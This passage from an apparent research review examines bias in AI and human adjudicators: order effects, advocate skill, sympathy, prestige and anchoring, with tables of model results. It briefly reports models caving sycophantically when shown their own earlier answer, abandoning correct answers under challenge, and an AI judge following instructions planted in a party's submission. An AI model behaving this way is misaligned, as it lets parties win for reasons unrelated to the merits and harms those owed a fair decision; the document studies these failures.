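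Herasimchyk and colleagues write one layer as R = (1 − λ)I + λA, where A is the matrix of attention weights, I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and λ is the share given to A. Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives the predicted influence of each position on the end of the text, where the model writes its next token. They compared these predictions with measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average mismatch was 0.09, against 0.62 for an earlier theory that left out the residual connection. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) had earlier reported a similar weakness in the middle of prompts. In the layers that retrieve information, models gave less attention to a key fact there than to one at either end.

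This theory explains why position matters, but it can't predict which party will benefit. In a typical file, both statements come between the facts and the final instruction, so neither is at an end of the text. In Suttle and Lillis's trial, Qwen3-8B favoured the side presented first, while the larger Qwen3-32B favoured the other. Training may partly explain this. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models have learned from online discussions in which a stronger argument often follows a weaker one and rebuts it. That would explain the results on forum replies, but they didn't test it.

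More direct evidence comes from altering a model while it runs. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did this with 41 open models acting as judges. These models divide attention among many small units called heads. Disabling a few heads that the researchers had linked to position reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. A limited part of the model therefore accounts for much of the order effect, although roughly half or more of the effect remained.

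This susceptibility can also be detected just before the model gives its verdict. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their four models at that point. Given one pair whose result would change with the order and one whose result wouldn't, it rated the first as more susceptible 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. This shows that the activity contains information about the susceptibility, but not that the model uses it to reach a verdict. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give customers.

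### Order effects in human judgment

Human adjudicators can't take a swap test, so experimenters give different groups the same case in different orders. This can reveal a lean towards the side presented first or second, but not how many individual verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed.

In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli varied which side of a simulated trial presented its evidence first and whether each side began or ended with its strongest evidence. The side that went second had the advantage, and strong evidence tended to count for more when it came late.

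Timing can affect whether the side presented first or second has more influence. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) edited the transcript of a damages trial so that all the material for the plaintiff formed one block and all the material for the defendant formed another. The later block had more influence when a week separated the two and participants gave their opinions right after the second. The earlier block had more influence when participants received both together and gave their opinions a week later. The participants in these experiments were not experienced judges, so the results are only indirect evidence about courts.

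One explanation for the advantage of going last, from Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992), is that people adjust their current belief with each piece of evidence instead of weighing all the evidence together. Suppose an adjudicator starts out 50% confident that the boots arrived. The courier's record, which supports delivery, closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, while the desk log, which counts against it, removes 40% of whatever confidence there is. If the courier's record comes first, confidence rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the desk log comes first, confidence falls to 30% and then rises to 58%, so the two orders lead to opposite findings. An adjudicator who followed probability theory would multiply the odds by a factor for each document and reach the same answer in either order.

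The model predicts that late evidence has more influence when people update their view after each item. When they judge only at the end and the evidence is simple, early evidence can have more influence.

Hearing opposing advocates in turn can introduce an order effect, but it may also weaken prejudgment. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave some participants reason to expect a guilty verdict before they heard the case. This expectation influenced the verdict less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did.

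### The order of cases in a day

The best-known study of order effects in court examined the order in which cases were heard rather than the order in which the parties presented. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges ruled for prisoners about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%.

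The size of that drop should raise suspicion, and critics soon found other explanations. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to succeed, usually came last within each group. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

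Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five, so towards the end of a session, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear more cases that are likely to be refused, even if hunger has no effect. Simulations by Andreas Glöckner (2016) showed that this could produce a large part of the drop. The original study is therefore weak evidence that a meal changes the chance of a favourable ruling by anything like 65 percentage points.

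Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found a much smaller effect in US asylum decisions. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. Chen and his colleagues estimate that this influence changed about 2% of decisions. They attribute it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites this pattern as a source of wrongful asylum refusals.

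An AI judge that receives each dispute in a fresh session can't be influenced by previous cases. An institution that puts several disputes into one prompt to save money removes this protection, because the judge then has the earlier files and decisions in its context when it decides the later disputes.

### Who speaks first, and who replies

Procedural rules usually set the order by role. The party that wants something from the court begins, because the other side can't answer a case it hasn't heard. In US federal appeals, the appellant opens and concludes the oral argument. In a US federal criminal trial, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution may reply. The usual justification for this order is that the prosecution has the burden of proof.

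Other legal systems give the last word to the defence. In England, the prosecution's closing speech comes before the defence's. In Germany, the prosecutor may reply to the defence, but the accused then has the right to speak last.

These rules prevent the parties from competing for the better position and give each side a chance to respond, but they don't remove order effects. A fixed order gives any advantage to the same role in every case, so the effect doesn't average out over many disputes. In Suttle and Lillis's reversed trials, the party presented first won only 44% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions, even though every party took each position once. A court that used this model for similarly hard cases and always put the claimant first would give respondents a lasting advantage. In consumer disputes the respondent is usually a company, so companies as a group would benefit.

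A right of reply gives one party both the first and the last word, as in the AAA's AI Arbitrator. This may offset the other side's advantage from speaking second, or it may overcorrect. A test that only switches two statements of equal length doesn't measure the effect of the reply. A tester would also have to compare results with and without the reply, and make sure it contains no new evidence or argument.

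An adjudicator doesn't have to read written submissions in the order they were filed. A human judge can read the respondent's brief first, and software can put either side first or run the case in both orders. The parties have little chance to object to the order unless the institution tells them how it arranges the file.

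## The skill of the advocates

Putting the two statements in a fair order does not correct for differences in how well each side argues. In the dispute over the boots, the shop can pay a lawyer to write its reply, while the customer types hers on a phone. Natural justice requires the adjudicator to hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless unless arguments can change the result. But if they can, the side with the weaker case may win because its advocate is more skilled.

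An advocate can help a party in two ways. In a dispute over a delivery, the customer's lawyer may notice that the courier's record gives the wrong street number. That fact bears on the merits, and the adjudicator will decide better for hearing it. The lawyer may also restate more fluently a point the customer has already made, which should make no difference to the decision. Suttle and Lillis, whose trials also tested presentation order, set out to measure how far AI judges depend on the advocate, and then which kind of help was responsible.

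### Measuring persuadability

Persuadability is how far the result depends on who argued a side, with the case held fixed. Each of the four advocate models argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let every advocate win about half the time. For two advocates who meet in n trials and win w₁ and w₂ of them, the score is

p = |w₁ − w₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. p ranges from 0, when the wins are even, to 0.5, when one advocate wins every trial. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, here 75%. To average p over all six pairings of the four advocates, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences in wins and divide by twice the total number of trials.

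Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, chance variation always raises the score. With about 100 trials per pairing, even a judge indifferent to the advocates would average about 0.04. The lowest average that Suttle and Lillis report is 0.08, and all their scores are statistically significant.

Across the 20 judge configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The table shows results for eight configurations, taken from the trials in which the advocates had read only the facts, except for the last two columns, which come from a separate experiment with one-sided arguments.

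| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most uneven pairing | Changed its answer after a one-sided argument | Changed it when also shown its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, large reasoning budget (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, large reasoning budget | 60% | 73% | 11% | 55% |
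| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 67% | 82% | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 93% | 69% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 77% |

The advocates were all language models, and the gap in skill was usually widest between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. A company that drafts its reply with a current model could gain this kind of advantage over a customer who uses an outdated one, even if neither hires a lawyer.

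### Independent judgment, or confusion

GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning has the lowest scores in the table, but that doesn't show it is a good adjudicator. An adjudicator will score close to zero if she forms her own view of the case, because it then doesn't matter to her who wrote the briefs, but also if she can't tell a good brief from a bad one and tosses a coin.

To tell the two apart, Suttle and Lillis ran trials with an argument for one side only. Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone, then decided it again after reading an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. A model with a view of its own should mostly repeat its first decision. A model that evaluates arguments poorly will tend to accept the one it reads, since there is no opposing argument to confuse it.

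Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers in only 7% to 19% of these trials, compared with 82% for GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning and 86% for Magistral Small. Noise explains some of the small models' changes but not most of them, since two identical runs of either small model would disagree in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. The large models therefore seem to have scored low because they had a view of the case, and the small models because they couldn't compare arguments. The results for individual cases support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one party in 73% to 87% of the 15 appeals, regardless of who argued them, while GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning did so in only 40% to 53%.

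A model can also be too resistant to argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer no more often after reading an argument for the other side than it would have from noise alone. The cases were appeals that had divided senior judges, so a good opposing argument should at least occasionally change a fair-minded reader's mind. The model's predecessor did respond to arguments when given one from each side, so it would be too strong to call the whole model family closed to persuasion.

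At the other extreme, Qwen3-32B with reasoning changed its answer 93% of the time. When one party files nothing, as many defendants in consumer debt lawsuits do, a model like this may simply adopt the other party's case unless its instructions hold that party to its burden of proof.

The last column of the table comes from a variant in which the model also received its own earlier answer, with the opposing argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis expected this to make models stick to their answers. It did so with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and the large open models, but it made the Claude models less likely to stick to theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 11% to 55%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning from 29% to 88%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. When two parties argue against each other, there is no single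 user to agree with, which would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked fairly independent in the main trials.

A change of answer in a hard case may not be a mistake, but abandoning the known correct answer to a question is. In *Who Flips?* (2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues tested seven models, none of them a Claude model, on exam questions from 57 subjects, then challenged each correct answer with an argument for a wrong one. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, abandoned 23%. The rate rose for all seven, by about 7 percentage points on average, when they were told they had written the opposing argument themselves.

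Letting the losing party respond to a draft decision would improve the hearing. But if the software passes the objection to the model as the next message in a conversation about its own draft, it recreates the conditions in which the Claude models gave way most. A safer design would put both parties' comments in a new file and have a fresh session decide the case.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

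The influence of stronger advocates would be easier to defend if they won by finding better legal points. Suttle and Lillis tested whether they did by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. With the best points available to everyone, the gap between advocates should shrink if it came from content rather than style. It shrank for 14 of the 20 configurations, but never by a statistically significant amount.

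They then had the same model argue against itself, with only one copy seeing the real lawyers' arguments. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as advocates before four judges, and the informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and GPT-4o benefited more than GPT-5.1. If seeing the lawyers' arguments made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 0.4%. But that figure assumes the match-ups were independent, and they probably weren't, because the judges appear to have read the same arguments.

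Content therefore matters somewhat, but access to the real arguments made much less difference than the choice of advocate did. Some of the remaining difference between advocates may also come from content, because a weak advocate can have a good argument and still apply it badly to the facts.

Models generally have better knowledge of US law than of Irish law, and the judges were more persuadable on the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis take this as a sign that the judges were responding to legal substance, which models can evaluate better when they have more knowledge of the law. But one could equally expect that knowledge to make a model harder to persuade, and with only five cases per country, the US cases may just have been more evenly balanced.

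Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than two people choosing at random would, so their choices are a weak standard for checking the AI judges.

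A larger comparison outside law also found little agreement between models and people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of forum replies, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. Eight models judged whether each reply would succeed, and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Both people and models favoured longer replies and those with links to sources. People were also more receptive to new material and confident wording, while models preferred replies that reused the original post's vocabulary. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, such as professional expertise. In a court, giving little weight to emotional appeals may be a virtue, but deference to claimed expertise would help whichever party can afford an expert.

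The number of arguments affected some AI judges, but in opposite directions. Suttle and Lillis found that the side making more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time when the four Qwen configurations judged, but only 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro did. An advocate who knew which model was judging could add or remove points to suit it.

The type of argument also seemed to matter, since submissions based mainly on the wording of the law did better than those based mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others. But advocates may argue from purpose when the wording is against them, in which case their weak position would explain both the choice of argument and the loss. The argument labels are also unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and matched the human-checked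 label for the main argument only half the time.

A model can also follow text in a submission as an instruction, which can let a party win for reasons unrelated to the content or form of its argument.

These trials cannot show how persuadable an AI judge should be. The appeals had no agreed right answer, so a changed result could be an improvement or an error. Suttle and Lillis call the acceptable level of persuadability a political question. Where the law is clear, an advocate probably has less room to change the result. In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while human judges did so 52% of the time. The trials also fixed the facts in advance and limited each argument to 300 words. A real lawyer decides which documents to look for and which witnesses to call, so the full effect of representation could be considerably larger.

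### What lawyers change before human judges

People with lawyers usually do better in court than people without, but lawyers choose their clients. If they take the stronger cases, their clients will win more often even if the lawyers contribute nothing. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of studies that compared court records and considered almost none credible, for this and other reasons. Studies that assign lawyers at random avoid this selection problem.

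The clearest evidence on how much a lawyer's quality affects the outcome comes from Philadelphia, where one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer were randomly assigned a public defender and the rest got a private lawyer appointed by the court. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% and the probability of a life sentence by 62% compared with the appointed lawyers. Because the assignment was random, these differences show that the result depended heavily on the lawyer. But defence lawyers also investigate and negotiate pleas, so the figures measure much more than persuasion in the courtroom.

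Studies of whether having a lawyer helps have produced mixed results. In an experiment in Manhattan's housing court by Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001), tenants with a lawyer were more than four times as likely to keep their apartments. In the Massachusetts district court eviction cases that Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy studied in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. Nearly all tenants in both groups had already received help with their court forms. The same researchers found no significant effect on any important outcome in a parallel experiment in a Massachusetts housing court, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012).

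Greiner and Pattanayak found no clear effect from offering legal help to people claiming unemployment benefits. They followed 207 people whose claims were going to a hearing, some of whom were randomly offered help from a Harvard law school clinic. About 76% of those with an offer won, against 72% of those without. The true effect of an offer could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 6 percentage points in the win rate to an increase of 16. The comparison also understates the effect of having a lawyer, because some people without an offer found representation elsewhere. Their suggested explanations matter for the design of any procedure. The issues may have been simple, the people who called the clinic may have been capable of presenting their own cases, or the hearings may have been easy to manage without a lawyer.

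A lawyer's mere presence can influence how others value a case. In *The Signaling Effect of Pro se Status*, Quintanilla, Allen and Hirt gave people the same file on a sex discrimination claim and varied only whether the claimant had a lawyer. On average, 39 employment lawyers proposed settlements of $34,829 when she had a lawyer and $19,792 when she didn't. Members of the public, by contrast, tended to offer her more when she represented herself.

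This is close to a counterfactual edit, but the participants had to imagine advising the employer on its opening offer, not decide the case. An employer can reasonably offer less to an opponent who will struggle to take the claim to trial. *Underestimating the Unrepresented* reports experiments without that ambiguity, in which civil judges and mediators rated the merits of an otherwise identical family law case lower when the party had no lawyer. A tester could run the same experiment on an AI judge by changing only the name at the foot of the submission.

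Experience may matter too. *Examining procedural fairness in anti-doping disputes* summarises a study by Lederman and Hrung, which found that lawyers in US tax trials got better results than taxpayers who represented themselves, and that more experienced lawyers did better still. The taxpayers chose their own lawyers, though, so selection may explain some of the difference. Comparisons of results before arbitrators have the same problem, because parties to an arbitration normally choose their lawyers too.

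### Equality of arms

European human rights law addresses such imbalances through the principle of equality of arms, which requires that each party have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent. The principle doesn't guarantee lawyers of equal skill. But in *Steel and Morris v United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found a libel trial unfair because the defendants, two campaigners sued by McDonald's, had been refused legal aid and had largely defended themselves against the company's experienced legal team.

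Giving both sides the same form, deadline and word limit is easy, but it isn't enough to make an AI procedure equal. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, every advocate had the same facts and the same 300-word limit, and one of them could still win nine times out of ten. An institution could also offer both parties the same drafting tool, which would remove much of the difference in fluency. The shop could still have its lawyer rewrite the result unless the rules made both sides use the tool's version. Under that rule, a party would lose some control over its own case.

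Courts already try to help people who have no lawyer, through standard forms, self-help centres and lawyers who assist for a day or with a single task. In the dispute over the boots, an AI system could explain to the customer in plain language what she has to show and ask whether her building keeps a parcel log. The experiment in which advocates argued against copies of themselves modestly supports this kind of help, because the weaker advocate did better once it knew the main legal points. The helper should be separate from the AI judge, because otherwise the judge would be preparing one party's case.

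An adjudicator can also ask questions. German civil judges must point out gaps in the parties' submissions and let them respond. Common-law judges have traditionally left this to the lawyers, which makes little sense when one side has no lawyer. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022) reports that in most US state civil courts, more than three-quarters of cases involve at least one party without a lawyer. In debt and eviction cases, that party is typically the defendant. The judges in the study nevertheless kept proceedings legally complex and tightly controlled the evidence. One judge described how hard it was to be the referee "but also want to get involved".

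That remark reflects a worry that a judge who helps one side will appear partial. An AI system could reduce this worry by asking its questions in every case. Before deciding, it would list the facts on which the result depends and the evidence missing for each, send the same list to both parties, and let each respond to what the other adds. This would go further than the AAA, which lets the parties correct the summary. Their corrections can fix a misread exhibit but can't prompt anyone to supply a missing one.

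Questions alone may not close the gap. The Massachusetts district court already used mediation and some questioning by judges, yet tenants offered full representation still kept their homes about twice as often as tenants without that offer. An institution with an AI judge can at least measure what its own help achieves. It can take closed files in which one party had no lawyer, have a lawyer rewrite that party's statement without adding any facts, and count how often the winner changes. It can then run the same files again with the drafting help and the questions in place to see how much of the difference they remove.

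## Sympathy, anchors and the wording of the facts

Facts that have no bearing on the legal question can still influence the decision, however well each side argues. The customer may mention that she bought the boots for her father's funeral. The shop may attach a note showing that the card issuer's first reviewer rejected her claim. Researchers have tested the influence of sympathy by giving the same appeal to judges, law students and language models.

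### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

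Half the judges received a precedent that made such proof unnecessary and so favoured upholding the conviction, while the other half received one that required it and so favoured reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedents weren't binding, but law professors surveyed in advance expected them to matter more than the defendant's character.

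The precedent had no detectable effect on how often the judges upheld the conviction, but the defendant's character did, with a gap of 45 percentage points between the two men. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned character. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students at elite US law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024).

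In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the same appeal 100 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups reported in the paper.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
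| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The defendant made a difference almost entirely in the top row, where the precedent supported upholding the conviction. Of the ten judges who had that precedent and the sympathetic defendant, only four upheld his conviction. With the other precedent, the rates for the two defendants differed by only five points. Judges also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent favored reversing it. Neither law nor sympathy can explain this, so chance probably played a part. The overall gap in these figures is 37 points rather than 45 because they come from a dataset corrected for three judges who had voted to reverse although their written reasons supported upholding.

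GPT-4o followed precedent less strictly than its reputation suggests, upholding 76% of the convictions that should have been reversed under the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards upholding decisions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. In an ordinary appeal, this would disadvantage whoever lost the first time.

The small sample alone is unlikely to explain the weak effect of precedent, because a much larger experiment had a similar result. For *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and his colleagues had 299 judges from seven countries decide an appeal of this kind and set a sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and of an irrelevant number suggested for the sentence.

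### What newer models did with the same appeal

In January 2025, the first version of *Judge AI* concluded that the model was "a formalist judge, not a human judge". A formalist applies the legal rules and ignores everything else. The version published in 2026 adds six more models, and its results fit that description less well.

Four of the new models could read the entire file, and Posner and Saran ran each at two temperature settings. The defendant's character affected the decisions in four of these eight set-ups: both of Llama 4 Scout's, one of GPT-4.1's and one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro set-up, the effect went against the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting.

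Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues about character because they had to give it summaries of the longest documents. But those cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. For two of the newer models, the effect appeared at one temperature and not at the other, so it may be partly noise. When Posner and Saran later reran the experiment with the same settings, GPT-4o changed 24 of its 100 decisions.

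The comparison with law students also looks weaker for the newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60, so it counts as "closer to students" without closely resembling either group.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. Telling it that real judges consider sympathy didn't work. It mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work in its reasons and then set it aside. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, sympathy did affect its answers, but the paper reports that it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did. Testers therefore have to give an AI judge the exact instructions it will have in use, because a different role can make it respond to a fact it otherwise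 ignores.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are rare, so Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary case. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court put her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap.

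Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both parties lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, using details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs.

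Sympathy had no detectable effect this time, but the evidence on human judges is mixed. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports another experiment, in which judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt that had paid for a sick relative's care than one that had paid for a spring break trip.

The law had little influence on Klerman and Spamann's judges either, since they reached the intended answer only 52% of the time. GPT-5's perfect record in *Silicon Formalism* comes from 200 runs of the same case. None of the eight models in that study showed a sympathy effect, but their legal accuracy varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time, o4-mini 79%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was correct in South Dakota but not in Wyoming.

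The judges applied the cap in 31% of their cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Their rate differed from the expected one by 17 percentage points under South Dakota's loose standard and by 8 under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran infer that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person most of her award, whether or not she was likeable. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick similarly avoided the cap.

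Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. It lists several connections for a court to weigh, and the legal materials allow departures from the law of the shared home state. If Posner and Saran are right, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and GPT-5's 100% score partly shows that it chose the same permissible reading every time.

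### Impartiality, or a loss of judgment

If the law makes a defendant's character irrelevant, impartiality requires ignoring it. Posner still doubts that this makes a model the better judge. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

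Most people would not, but that doesn't settle the matter. Students lack experience that judges need, but experience can also teach bad habits, and this may be one that the students haven't picked up.

A better argument comes from legal realism, the view that judges look beyond formal rules to morality and consequences, and sometimes should. *Judge AI* argues that judges who can depart from a rule prevent absurd results and so maintain public confidence in the law. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, identify this as one of the study's main points.

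The two experiments don't support this argument equally. A judge who avoids the damages cap for every badly injured plaintiff may be exceeding her authority, but she treats like cases alike and would decide the same way if the plaintiff had a different character. But a judge who frees the remorseful commander and not the defiant one, on the same evidence and law, is basing the decision on who the defendant is.

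This is worse because no judge in the war crimes experiment wrote that remorse had counted, so a prosecutor reading the decision would have nothing to answer or appeal. Legislators who want remorse to count can write it into law, as many have done for sentencing, and it then becomes part of the merits. *Judge AI* concedes that a judge could treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended, but none of the judges gave that reason.

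Departing from the rules also has drawbacks. *Judge AI* cites a study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered the seriousness of the charge. Kleinberg and his colleagues calculated that following a statistical model instead could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing crime.

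Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises an objection that no such experiment can resolve. The objection is that an AI judge would be undesirable however accurately it predicted what a good judge would decide, because its predictions would rest on correlations, for instance between patterns of syntax in legal texts. This is an objection to letting a machine decide at all, so it applies equally to a perfectly impartial machine.

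### Victims and prestige

People tend to see someone as more moral after learning that she has been wronged, and this can affect whom an adjudicator believes, even though being wronged isn't evidence of good character. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models for this effect by having them rate a student who lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other.

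Models rated the student's moral character higher when the classmate broke the iPad, by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on a nine-point scale. The comparable increase for people is 0.5 points. In the dispute over the boots, this could make a model's reasoning circular. If the model first sees the customer as a victim, it may find her more honest, and so believe her when she says the parcel never came.

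The same study varied the prestige of a company accused of discriminating against its employees. The models awarded 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with about three times in the human benchmark. Changing an embezzler's job from receptionist to doctor added about a year to DeepSeek's average sentence but made little difference to the averages of the other models that answered. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it affects jurors.

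These results are only suggestive, because there were only ten valid answers per version. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so a few extreme answers could have produced much of the difference. The edits may also have changed relevant facts. A doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses their trust more seriously than a receptionist who does the same, and a court may need a larger award to deter a richer company.

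### Dice, demands and earlier scores

A number can influence a decision without making anyone look better or worse. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll two dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before sentencing a shoplifter. The participants first said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9.

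One way to measure an anchor's strength is to divide the change in the answers by the change in the anchor, which here gives 2.53 divided by 6, or 42%. An adjudicator unaffected by the dice would score 0%, and one who repeated the number rolled would score 100%.

Anchors in real cases are rarely this arbitrary. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) asked US federal magistrate judges to award damages for a serious injury. Some of the judges first had to rule on a baseless motion in which the defendant argued that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, about 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

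People who know a subject may still be swayed by an anchor. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie say that even legal scholars, who know how long law review articles are, would probably change their estimate of the average length after considering a ridiculously high figure. In a meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) found an effect on average, though its size varied widely between experiments.

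Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the dice experiment for Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. They told it the total of two dice and then described a shoplifting case. Its average sentence was 6.25 months when the total was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9, so by the same measure the anchor's strength was only 5%.

That is much weaker than the effect on people, but differences between the tests may account for some of the gap. Jev never had to compare the sentence with the dice, and it could only choose a sentence from 3 to 9 months. It also spread its probabilities widely over that range, which keeps the average near the middle whatever the dice show. Familiarity with the case may have helped too. Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 responses, but got a rewritten version wrong in all 500. Imperatrice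 and her colleagues didn't use a rewritten version of the sentencing case.

They also tested whether describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains changed Jev's choices. In the classic human experiment, this change reduced the share of people choosing a sure outcome over a gamble from 72% to 22%. Jev's rate fell only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points. In a rewritten scenario, the same change in wording lowered that probability by 11 points. The wording affected the model's assessment even though its choice rarely changed. In a closer case, a shift of that size could change the winner, so a tester who can see the probabilities should record them along with the verdicts.

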